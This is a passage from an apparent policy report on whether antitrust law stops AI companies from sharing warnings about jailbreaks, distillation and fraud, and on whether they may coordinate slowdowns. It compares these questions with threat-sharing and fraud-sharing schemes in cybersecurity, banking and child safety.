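Like the 2015 Act, the bill does not allow price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. It leaves out the 2015 Act's ban on exchanging customer lists and competitive plans, probably because companies need to share lists of fake accounts, which are formally customers, to fight distillation, and need to discuss their plans to coordinate a delay. Company A would still have trouble justifying sharing a table of its customers by sector, since it would have to prove that the exchange served security and almost nothing else.

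A separate clause would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing beforehand, and the notice would stay confidential. The bill requires this notice only for delays and limits, although a summary by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, describes it as a condition of any coordinated action. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop companies that failed to prove their purpose, or whose cooperation was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

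The bill does not mention fraud, so whether it would protect companies that share a fraud case would depend largely on who was behind the fraud.

| What A wants to tell B | Would the bill cover it? |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak that gets help with a biological weapon | Yes |
| Accounts that a Chinese lab uses for distillation | Probably, if A can prove its purpose |
| A covert influence campaign for the Russian state | Probably |
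| A covert influence campaign for a private client in a friendly country | No |
| A fraud scheme that raises money for North Korea | Probably |
| The same scheme, run by a private gang | No |

Influence operations fit most easily under the last of the six risks. The Chinese operators who reached ChatGPT through VPNs arguably used it without authorization. A company that wanted to warn others about them would need to show that the use benefited the Chinese state, and the operators' apparent work for provincial governments might be enough.

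A private group that shares warnings about romance scams would remain under ordinary antitrust law, which probably already allows such warnings. The bill could make lawyers slightly more nervous about sharing them if the lawyers concluded that Congress had listed the subjects that were safe to discuss and left fraud out.

Supporters had been trying to put the exemption into the annual defence bill. Representative Bob Latta offered a version in June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026). It withheld the exemption if either the FTC or the Attorney General determined that companies were acting in bad faith or engaging unreasonably in anticompetitive conduct. The July bill removed the FTC's role and left the decision to a court. Schiff and Banks filed their own amendment on 13 July. It was "ordered to lie on the table" (Congressional Record, 2026), meaning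 the Senate received it without voting on it.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). There is no public sign that the exemption has become law, either in the defence bill or on its own.

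### Warning a rival and agreeing to slow down

In the autumn of 2026 the exemption became part of a larger argument about whether AI companies should slow down together. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. He wanted the government to mediate or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not need an exemption or new legislation to begin.

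Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, they seek to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that an agreement to slow down makes subscriptions worth less than they would have been under competition (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down by itself, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

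*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's about not waiting for one. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs asked for government support to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs will have to show that these statements amount to an agreement, because four executives can endorse the same idea on social media without promising each other anything.

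If AI companies agreed to develop products more slowly, they would be in a weak position under existing antitrust law. Such an agreement between competitors resembles an agreement to produce less, which can be automatically illegal. Courts are also reluctant to accept safety as an excuse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. The companies could argue that delaying a dangerous product for a few weeks is very different from refusing to compete on price, but no court has settled that question for AI.

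| What A and B do | Under the law today | Under the July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| A tells B about a jailbreak or a banned account | Rule of reason, very likely lawful | Exempt, for covered risks |
| A and B both agree to refuse a certain reseller | Possibly an illegal boycott | Unclear, since one clause rules out boycotts and another allows joint limits on "use" |
| A and B agree to delay their next models | Possibly illegal automatically | Exempt after notice, if the exclusive purpose is to reduce a covered risk |

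Most opponents of an exemption have had the third row of the table in mind. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said in a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law, because they could collude to stifle competition. The companies had asked for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown, which Trump administration officials dismissed as "moat-digging", or building a barrier around their own businesses, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubts companies are sincere when they ask for both more regulation and permission to agree on limits.

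These critics can point to a precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution to delay installing cleaner equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge. Companies that agree to wait for safety also save money by waiting, and outsiders find it hard to tell which was the main reason.

Supporters of the July bill mostly talk about Chinese espionage. Google's head of government affairs said the bill would give the industry clear rules for sharing threat intelligence. Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, conceded that information sharing between rivals can harm competition but thought the exemption was well designed to limit that risk. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, addressed secrecy most directly, arguing that companies would "lose the excuse for staying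 silent". All three statements are in a press release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026).

Supporters also point out that the bill has safeguards, and that someone who wants to fix prices would be foolish to notify the Justice Department first. This addresses concerns about secret cartels better than concerns about open ones, because several large companies could announce a delay for a plausible safety reason, and the Attorney General would then have to go to court to stop it.

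In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of independent antitrust specialists whether agreements to slow down or coordinate new AI capabilities need special protection. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reject an antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from the authorities. One respondent mentions the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worries that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete.

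Nobody in this argument has publicly objected to one company warning another about a scam. But the bill's sponsors combined warnings and slowdowns in one exemption, so the warnings, which are easier to agree on, depend on the slowdowns. A bill with only the clause on exchanging information would probably meet much less opposition, although that clause doesn't cover fraud.

### Is the legal fear well founded?

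Lawyers have some reason to worry. *Buist* shows that plaintiffs can turn a few public statements into a lawsuit in less than a week. Even a weak case costs millions of dollars to defend and can expose a company's internal emails. The authorities have also withdrawn the guidance companies used to rely on. The 2014 statement shows that lawyers in other industries gave the same cautious advice about sharing information on cyberattacks, so AI companies did not invent the problem to cover up a commercial motive.

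The fear of antitrust liability is much better founded for agreements to act together than for warnings. The Supreme Court allowed competitors to warn each other about fraud in 1925, and the antitrust authorities took a similar view of warnings about cyberattacks in 2014. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, from an antitrust lawyer's perspective, that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The companies' behaviour supports this, since they have shared jailbreaks, discussed how to recognise distillers and tested each other's models without an antitrust exemption.

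AI companies have also not asked for legal protection to share information about ordinary crime. Banks's office quotes 16 supporters of the July bill, including Google, and none mentions scams. If antitrust law were the main thing stopping companies from warning each other about romance-scam groups, we would expect at least one to ask Congress to add fraud to the list of covered risks.

Antitrust law is a more convincing reason not to exchange customer breakdowns, but those are also what the companies most want to hide for commercial reasons. If companies don't exchange them, that alone doesn't show whether the reason is legal or commercial.

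Companies unsure whether a warning is legal can describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. The electricity institute received one in 2000. Just Security considers the procedure too slow for AI because it often takes months. That delay is a problem when a new jailbreak is spreading, but it matters less for a standing arrangement to exchange scam scripts, which would last for years. The labs have also been raising antitrust concerns for years, which is long enough to have requested a letter. As far as is publicly known, neither the Forum nor any AI company has asked for one about such an arrangement.

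## How do rival firms share cybersecurity threats, and does it work?

Banks have warned each other about hackers through a shared organization since 1999, under the same antitrust law that AI companies cite as an obstacle. Security software companies also exchange what they find, even though they compete on how well they know attackers. The US government has run a free service for exchanging threat information since 2016.

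All three schemes mainly share indicators, such as the fingerprint of a malware file or the address of the server that controls it. When criminals attack a bank with malware, its security staff can record these details. A second bank can load them into its own defences, which then block the file and the server without anyone having to read a report.

### A members' club for banks

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a non-profit body for regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Its *Operating Rules* bar regulators from its channels, except for staff who protect the regulator's own systems. A bank can therefore admit a problem there without telling its supervisor.

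Suppose a bank finds a website that imitates its login page. An employee submits the web address to FS-ISAC's sharing platform, where software extracts the indicators and checks them against earlier reports and outside databases. FS-ISAC then sends an alert to members, grouped by region or interest, and names the bank only if the bank agrees. Some members also receive an automated feed that their security systems can read directly. The platform also accepts reports of fraud, such as stolen card details and attempts to take over customers' accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement mostly leaves out fraud.

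Each piece of information carries a marking from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which sets how far recipients may pass it on.

| Marking | Who may receive it |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the recipients whom the source specifies |
| Amber | Staff of the recipient who need to know, and service providers bound to confidentiality |
| Green | Other members, peers, trusted government bodies and contracted service providers, but not the public |
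| White | Anyone |

FS-ISAC treats unmarked information as amber, and members must respect the markings even after they leave. The newest version of the protocol, which the retail industry's sharing body uses, has a fifth marking that limits information to the recipient's organisation.

The markings limit who may receive information but not what recipients do with it. InGuardians' *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* reproduces an earlier edition of the standard, which states that the markings were not designed to restrict recipients' actions. If company A sent B an amber warning naming the Portuguese insurer, someone at B could decide that sales needed to know and let the head of sales read it.

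Sharing bodies therefore add rules of their own. FS-ISAC members may not discuss any company's prices, sales or plans, or recommend a boycott, and each must decide for itself how to act on an alert. A member that breaks these rules can lose its membership and forfeit the rest of its annual fee. Australia's sharing body for critical infrastructure, CI-ISAC, goes further. Its *CI ISAC Operating Rules v6.0* (2026) forbid members from using what they learn there to gain "any competitive advantage" over one another.

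FS-ISAC doesn't require its members to share threat information. All members pay fees, so even those that share nothing help fund the analysts. FS-ISAC also considers how much applicants share when it fills its regional threat committees. Small American banks and credit unions can choose to receive only the most critical alerts. Receiving alerts without contributing is free riding, but a large bank loses nothing when a small credit union reads its warning. Outsiders can't easily tell how many members contribute, because the alerts don't name their sources.

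### A free government service

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, runs Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which is free to join and doesn't require participants to contribute. A company signs the terms of use, connects its security software to the service, and can then send indicators in a standard machine-readable format. CISA's software checks them for personal information and passes anything doubtful to a human reviewer. CISA removes the sender's name, adds a score that helps recipients judge the indicator, and releases it with its TLP marking. Other participants' software can collect it within moments. Federal agencies have their own collection, and another is open to all participants.

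The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reviews the service every two years. The figures below come from the inspector general's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, and include defensive measures as well as indicators.

| Year | Participants | Items shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
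| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The volume of sharing has changed mostly because one participant left and another joined. A federal agency that had shared about 9 million items stopped in 2022, over security concerns according to The Record, and the total collapsed. A private security platform joined in March 2024, and that year it supplied 89 per cent of the items in the public collection and 83 per cent of those in the federal one, or about 8.8 million of the 10.3 million in total. Without it, sharing would have grown by roughly 40 per cent in 2024 instead of almost tenfold. The platform added more than 4 million items to each collection, so the total probably counts many of them twice.

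The service was already disappointing its users in 2020, when both volume and membership peaked. The DHS inspector general found that its information in 2019 and 2020 "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*.

Participants told CISA that the number of indicators bothered them less than the difficulty of finding the ones relevant to their industry. Many security products also handled the standard format badly. The Treasury did not use AIS in 2023 or 2024, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). In May 2024 the Treasury launched its own feed for financial institutions, with data chosen to suit their needs.

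The joint report concluded that sharing across the government had improved over those two years. That is hard to reconcile with AIS, where participation in 2024 was still 65 per cent below its peak. The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or around $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. The ten participants who gave the inspector general their views found the service useful, but he had asked 135, and those who had lost interest were presumably less likely to answer.

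### Competing vendors who must contribute

The Cyber Threat Alliance is the closest precedent for AI companies, because its members sell rival products. It began in 2014, when the heads of two security companies agreed on it over coffee, according to Palo Alto Networks' *We Can't Do It Alone*. Cisco and Symantec have also been members. The alliance had 26 vendors when it passed 100 million shared observations (single items such as a file fingerprint or a network address), according to SC Media.

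Every member of the Cyber Threat Alliance connects its systems to a common platform and must share a minimum amount of information. A company can't pay to be excused. Palo Alto Networks, a founding member, explains in *The Cyber Threat Alliance* that the requirement exists because large companies in many sharing schemes supply most of the information, smaller ones mostly consume it, and the large companies come to resent this.

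The alliance tells members which company supplied each item but removes anything that identifies victims. FS-ISAC withholds the source's name. The difference makes sense because a bank that reports an attack may be admitting a weakness, while a security vendor that finds new malware wants the credit.

Members also share research with each other before publishing it, so that their rivals' customers are protected by the time attackers read the report. AI companies could easily do the same, and exchanging drafts might have connected Microsoft's and Anthropic's accounts of the hotel Wi-Fi hackers sooner.

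A minimum contribution makes every member share something, but it doesn't ensure that what they share is useful. Attackers often alter a piece of malware slightly for each victim, and every altered copy has a new fingerprint, so a vendor could meet a numerical quota with thousands of nearly worthless entries. The 100 million observations don't show how many attacks the alliance prevented.

The alliance tries to look beyond raw counts. AVAR's *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* describes ten types of information, from indicators to warnings for particular targets, and advises each company to share what it is best placed to see. A vendor that filters email sees the message that carries the malware, and one that protects laptops sees what the attachment does once somebody opens it. The fraud group in the earlier example similarly splits its work between companies B and C.

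### How little the lists overlap

In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues tested whether different organisations see different threats by comparing 47 lists of suspicious network addresses and 8 lists of malware fingerprints. The lists came from public blocklists, a paid service and Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform where hundreds of organisations shared data.

One measure of overlap is a list's exclusive contribution, the share of its entries that appear on no other list. If 50 of a list's 1,000 entries appear elsewhere, its exclusive contribution is 95 per cent. A few lists overlapped substantially, but most did not, and most indicators appeared on only one list. The lists also varied widely in size. Among those that tracked computers scanning the internet for weak points, one held 361,004 addresses and another 1,572. A second round of measurements two years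 later gave much the same results.

Lists that cover different threats will naturally differ, so *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors that both claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. The vendors' licences forbid customers to share the data with researchers, so one of the team became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both. The comparison used 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018.

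For those 22 groups, the vendors had only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent of their indicators in common, depending on the type. When both had the same indicator, one had it a month later than the other on average. If anything, the method overstated the overlap, because it treated an indicator as valid for 360 days, while Li and colleagues used 30.

Small overlaps are an argument for sharing, since each company could learn a lot from the other. They also suggest that both are missing most of what is there. Suppose that two vendors each list 1,000 indicators for one group and that 30 appear on both lists (invented numbers). B has found 3 per cent of what A found. If the vendors search independently, B has probably found about 3 per cent of everything, so there are about 33,000 indicators in all:

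1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 33,000

Together the two vendors have 1,970 of them, or 6 per cent. If the vendors watch different countries or industries, their findings will overlap less than those of independent searchers would, and the true total will be lower than the estimate.

Two AI companies could use this method to roughly estimate how many fraud groups that use both their models have escaped them, which neither could do alone. They would compare the groups each had caught and base the estimate on the overlap. They would need to match the groups, but not reveal how many customers they have.

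Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used such paid services, the best of which cost between $100,000 and $650,000 a year. These customers worried surprisingly little about what the vendors missed, and valued small, well-chosen sets of information that didn't waste their analysts' time.

A larger experiment began in the spring of 2020, when volunteers formed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to block websites that exploited the pandemic. More than 4,000 people joined. Bouwman and another team followed the coalition for a 2022 paper, *Helping hands*, and found that its blocklist mostly repeated what the security industry already knew.

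The coalition checked each web domain with VirusTotal, a service that compares the verdicts of many security products, and listed it only if enough of them classed it as malicious. This kept false alarms rare, but it also excluded many of the new domains that volunteers had found. Only between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent of the listed domains were related to COVID-19. Existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4 per cent of all the domains when the coalition listed them, but only 25.1 per cent of those related to COVID-19, so the volunteers did add something in that small part.

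AI companies that exchange warnings could make the same mistake. If B acted on A's warning about a new scam only after a third company had confirmed it, B would be slowest to act on the warnings that mattered most. B could instead search its own records when it received an unconfirmed warning, and ban users only if it found evidence there.

### Why firms share, and why they stop

Usefulness seems to matter more than legal protection. The protections of the 2015 Cybersecurity Act were in force the whole time that AIS was losing two-thirds of its participants, so an increase in legal risk was not why they left.

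The Act's recent lapses offer similar evidence. After the six-week gap in 2025, it lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The lapses were short, though, and Daniel mostly sees companies that already share.

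Daniel does think the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. AI companies are in that position with ordinary misuse. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) also credits the Act's protections with giving companies the confidence to start sharing. The law may therefore matter most at the beginning, when a lawyer has to approve something new, and much less once sharing is routine.

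Bureaucracy Times reports that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, named uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools. Daniel thinks a good lawyer could fit much of what AI companies need into the Act's existing definitions, but he would like Congress to add distillation attacks to them.

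The effect of requiring contributions is harder to judge. The Cyber Threat Alliance requires them and has lasted, while AIS doesn't and came to depend on one participant. But the alliance also picks members who hold valuable data, whereas AIS accepted almost anyone who signed its terms. FS-ISAC has lasted for more than 25 years without a minimum contribution, so a quota can't be essential. However, its member banks share an industry and many of the same attackers, which makes one bank's warning more likely to be relevant to the others.

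Trust also depends on the rules about whether contributors are named. FS-ISAC lets users of its forum for central banks and financial regulators submit information anonymously, and promises that their submissions "will pose no competitive threat". Even central banks, which hardly compete for customers, wanted this promise in writing.

None of these schemes asks members for information about their ordinary customers. A malware fingerprint, for example, doesn't show how many customers a bank has. This is probably the main reason commercial secrecy has caused so little trouble in cybersecurity, and it makes the comparison with AI difficult.

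### When the attacker is a customer

Unlike a bank's threat indicators, which describe outside attackers, an AI company's misuse records describe its own customers, who opened an account, accepted the company's terms and perhaps paid for a subscription. These customers are very different from one another, however.

| Who misuses company A's model | What a warning could reveal | How well the cybersecurity model fits |
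|---|---|---|
| A distiller or fraud group with fake accounts | Almost nothing about A's real customers | Well |
| A criminal with an API key stolen from a real customer | The name of the customer | Well, if A leaves the name out, as security vendors do with victims |
| A fraud group that works through a business customer's app | Which app runs on A's model, and perhaps how much traffic it has | Partly, since A can describe the technique but not the app |
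| A real customer who breaks the rules | That customer's identity and conversations | Badly |

The fraud group that moved from A to B belongs in the first row with the distillers, because A's database lists its accounts as customers but they aren't genuine ones. The last row contains people with real names and a claim to privacy, and a mistake about them does more harm than a mistake about a server. Wrongly blocklisting a network address makes some traffic fail until the entry expires, but the job seeker whose résumé was wrongly flagged could lose access to two services.

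Even in the first row, B can't use a warning as automatically as a bank uses a malware fingerprint. A malware file is malicious wherever it turns up, but a request for an affectionate message may come from a fraud group or a shy person, so B can't block everything that matches A's description of a romance scam. Somebody has to search for the pattern, read the results in context and decide, which uses up the analysts' time that Bouwman and colleagues' interviewees were trying to save. AI companies would probably gain more from a few well-explained warnings each month than from a feed with millions of entries.

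Anonymity also works less well among AI companies. FS-ISAC can hide a bank among its many members, but the Frontier Model Forum has only six members. If a warning describes a trick that works only on video models, B can guess who sent it. The Cyber Threat Alliance's approach of naming the contributor and protecting the victims would suit the Forum better. It would do A little harm, because the warning shows that A caught the group.

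Members of a small forum can also easily notice who isn't contributing, so they could enforce a minimum contribution. They should count the warnings that helped another member find misuse, because a count of reported accounts could be inflated with abandoned ones. But this would require members to report back what they found, and some may not want to tell a rival that a fraud group had been using their model for months.

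The success of the Cyber Threat Alliance weakens the argument that rivals can't share what they know. Its members share some of their knowledge of attackers even though they sell it. AI companies sell access to models, so a company that describes a romance scam carried out with its model gives away nothing that its customers pay for.

But the same fact makes the alliance's main penalty, expulsion, stronger than it would be in AI. An expelled security vendor would have a worse product to sell. An AI company that other labs excluded from warnings about distillation might suffer in a similar way, but exclusion from warnings about romance scams would hurt it much less, because the victims are mostly people with no connection to the company.

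## How do banks and online platforms share information about abusive customers?

Sharing information about fraud is a closer precedent for AI companies than sharing information about malware, because the abuser is often the firm's own customer. A bank that finds a forged payslip in a loan application usually also has the applicant's name, address and date of birth. Sharing these details with other banks may prevent further fraud, but it may also shut an innocent person out of banking.

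### How a British bank files a case

Cifas is a non-profit body that runs the UK's National Fraud Database. Its nearly 800 members include banks, retailers, insurers and telecoms companies. Under Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles*, members must file their own cases if they want to search everyone else's. A case has to meet four conditions:

- the member has reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime;
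- the evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous;
- the conduct fits one of the database's defined types of case;
- the member has refused, withdrawn or ended a product because of the fraud.

The fourth condition prevents a phone company from listing a customer as a fraudster while still collecting the customer's monthly payments. It has a few exceptions, such as a product that the member is obliged to provide.

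When the same person applies to another member for a credit card, that member searches the database and finds the case. It decides for itself what to do, but the principles require it to consider the case in light of the product requested. A false address on an old phone contract should presumably matter less in an application for a basic bank account than in one for a large loan.

If a fraudster applies for a loan in someone else's name, members also file the victim's name in the database, under a different label, so that other members check applications in that name more carefully. Cifas runs a separate intelligence service for information that falls short of the four conditions. Members with enough evidence for the main database must file there instead.

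No AI developer is publicly known to file cases with Cifas, but an AI company could make the same distinction between confirmed cases and suspicions. Company A could report the romance-scam group's forty linked accounts as confirmed, and send B a separate note about ten more accounts that behaved oddly.

### How American banks warn each other

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, protects US financial institutions that tell each other directly about suspicious activity. It does not create a database. Sphinx's *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing* lists four conditions: a bank must register with FinCEN (the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau), check that the other institution has registered, share only for a permitted purpose, and keep the information confidential. FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* defines the permitted purpose as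 identifying, and where appropriate reporting, possible terrorist activity or money laundering.

The legal protection for banks that share information about customers is unusually broad. It covers liability under federal and state law and under contracts, and a bank doesn't have to tell the customer that it shared the information. AI companies that worry about confidentiality clauses in their business contracts would need similar protection, because an antitrust exemption would not release them from those clauses.

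Many banks still hesitated to discuss fraud, which the law does not mention by name. On 12 June 2026 FinCEN published guidance that clearly includes fraud, reasoning that people launder its proceeds. According to *Patriot Act 'Safe Harbor' Covers Fraud* (2026), banks can share surveillance video, network addresses and warning signs such as large transfers to new payees. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* adds that a bank can warn a second bank without having reason to think the suspect is a customer there, since the second bank may use the warning to decide whether to open an account. Company A would be in the same position if it warned Company B before the fraud group arrived there.

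American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* notes that the guidance is FinCEN's interpretation and that no court has tested it. If banks now share much more information about fraud, that would be evidence that legal doubt had been holding them back.

AI companies can't use Section 314(b), because it covers only financial institutions and their associations. Two banks could compare what they know about the romance-scam victims' payments, but company A, which has the scammers' script, could not join them with the same legal protection.

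### Scam signals and the March 2026 accord

The Global Signal Exchange collects technical signals of scams, such as fraudulent web links, from companies in different industries. Oxford Information Labs, a British non-profit, runs the exchange and founded it with Google and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. SecurityBrief's *Global Signal Exchange unveils upgraded fraud platform* (2026) reports that accredited members, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, can share signals in real time. Cifas has also joined and contributed almost 500 signals on the first day.

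On 16 March 2026, eleven companies signed an accord in Vienna, promising to share threat intelligence and coordinate their defences against scammers. *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. These are five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum; the sixth, Anthropic, did not sign. According to The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord*, the signatories will send signals to the Global Signal Exchange and use those sent by others.

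The accord weakens the contrast between the labs' active work against distillation and their apparent inactivity against scams. Five of the Forum's members, a majority, publicly promised to cooperate on scams three weeks before Bloomberg reported the joint work on distillation. But four of the five also run shops, social networks, email or advertising businesses that scammers use directly, and their co-signatories include Target and Levi Strauss. None of them has said whether it will share what it learns about scams from the use of its AI models. An exchange built for signals such as fraudulent links can't as easily handle the script of a romance scam, which needs a paragraph of explanation.

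### Child-safety signals and image fingerprints

Technology companies cooperate most closely against child sexual abuse, and AI companies take part.

The older method is to share fingerprints of known abusive images. A child-protection body confirms that an image is abusive and adds its fingerprint to a list, and companies check uploaded images against that list. Tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA produce similar fingerprints for similar images, so a slightly cropped picture still matches, whereas changing one word of a text stops an ordinary hash from matching.

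Video fingerprints are harder to share because companies use incompatible formats. The Tech Coalition is an industry body of 60 companies that fight online child abuse. Its *Annual transparency report 2025* describes a project with Google, Meta and the US clearing house for child exploitation reports that computes fingerprints in several formats for the same known videos. An OpenAI employee sits on the coalition's board, and the image-generator company Stability AI joined in 2025. That year Anthropic joined GIFCT, an equivalent body for counter-terrorism, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). GIFCT's members share fingerprints of terrorist material, but Anthropic's membership doesn't show how much it uses them.

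Fingerprints can only find images that someone has already reported. In 2023 the Tech Coalition therefore launched Lantern, through which companies also share web links, keywords and details of offenders' accounts. The *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case that began when police asked Meta about a man distributing abuse images. Meta found signs of payments and shared what it knew through Lantern. The payments company Block then found 18 Cash App accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material, closed them and told the authorities. Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts, and several police agencies made arrests. Block would have struggled to recognise those payments by itself, because a payment to an abuser looks the same as other payments.

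Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* lists OpenAI among the 35 current participants in Lantern, the coalition's signal-sharing program. But all 5,641 of Lantern's signals about AI-related abuse in 2025 came from social media companies. These signals were links, most commonly to services that use AI to undress people in photographs. The Tech Coalition planned a working group in 2026 for participants that offer AI services.

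### How far to trust the numbers

| Scheme | Latest figures | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Cifas | Nearly 800 members; over 444,000 cases and £2.4 billion in prevented losses in 2025; over 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026 | Cifas, from its members' cases |
| Section 314(b) | About 6,100 registered institutions, out of more than 324,000 that could be eligible | A vendor's estimate; FinCEN's latest listed summary dates from 2022 |
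| Global Signal Exchange | 1.2 billion signals | Its operator |
| Lantern | 35 companies; 983,602 signals and action against 31,504 accounts in 2025 | Participating companies, voluntarily |
| Image and video fingerprints | 37 Tech Coalition members use PhotoDNA; 435,000 videos processed in 2025 | The Tech Coalition's survey and project records |

The £2.4 billion in Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) works out at about £5,400 per case. The total is an estimate of prevented losses, so it depends on what fraudsters would have taken if members had accepted them. A fraudster who tried the same trick on three lenders might also be counted three times.

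The number of cases also isn't the number of fraudsters. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports nearly 130,000 identity fraud cases in the first half of 2026. In most of those, the name on the application presumably belonged to a victim.

Low registration for Section 314(b) is weaker evidence than it looks that legal protection isn't enough to make firms share information. Fewer than 2 per cent of the institutions in Sphinx's count have registered after nearly 25 years, but the big banks hold most of the accounts, and 6,100 institutions could cover most American customers. Neither figure measures how often banks warn each other.

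The Global Signal Exchange had about 320 million signals in July 2025, according to Identity Week's *Microsoft and Meta join the Global Signal Exchange*. SecurityBrief has since reported 1.2 billion. Spamhaus, which compiles lists of spammers' addresses, was an early contributor, so bulk feeds may account for much of the growth. New Business' *How 87 email addresses became 50,000 disruptions* makes a more interesting claim, but a "disruption" could be anything from a closed account to a blocked link. The exchange has not shown how many people it has kept from losing their savings.

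Lantern's figures show that a count of signals can be misleading. Companies shared 296,336 signals in 2024 and more than three times as many in 2025. But the number of accounts they acted against fell from 102,082 to 31,504, even though the number of companies reporting results rose from 10 to 26. Signals with account details, which are probably the most useful for finding a person, dropped from 52,761 to 6,941. Links and fingerprints made up 96 per cent of the signals shared in 2025.

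No outside body checks the totals in the 2025 report, which calls its results a minimum because companies choose whether to report them. It also warns that changes between years partly reflect changes in how companies track results. But the coalition wants participants to share more recent signals and several details about each offender, which suggests it sees the same problem.

Fingerprint matches can mislead in a different way. Amazon made most of the more than one million AI-related reports that the US clearing house received in 2025, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material*. All of Amazon's reports concerned known images that it had found while scanning material for training its AI models, according to Stanford CIS. The reports contained no information about how anyone had used those models, though a reader could take "AI-related" to mean that the images were AI-generated.

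### Keeping business information out

Commercial secrecy has not prevented any of these schemes, mainly because they leave out the information competitors would most want. Cifas members file fraud cases but not lists of good customers, account balances or sales. Economists call such negative records "black" information, and AI companies could easily limit their sharing in the same way.

A bank also can't browse the National Fraud Database for new customers. Cifas lets members search only to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, and only for people they have told how they may use their data, who are mostly their own applicants and customers. A competitor therefore learns nothing about the Portuguese insurer unless the insurer applies to it and has a fraud record.

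This kind of search would work less well for AI companies, because a banned user can return with a new email address and payment card. If one company instead asked another directly about each new user, it would reveal who was signing up, so the companies would need a neutral database or cryptographic matching. The database would work best for business accounts and for services that require identity documents.

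Rules that limit how members use shared information are easier to write than to enforce. Lantern covers only child sexual exploitation, and each company has to restrict access to dedicated staff, train them and pass an annual review. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* records that one of 26 participants could not meet these requirements and would not continue. The Frontier Model Forum could adopt a similar review and publish how many members passed. It has only six members, so people would probably try to guess which one had failed, but that might make the rule more effective.

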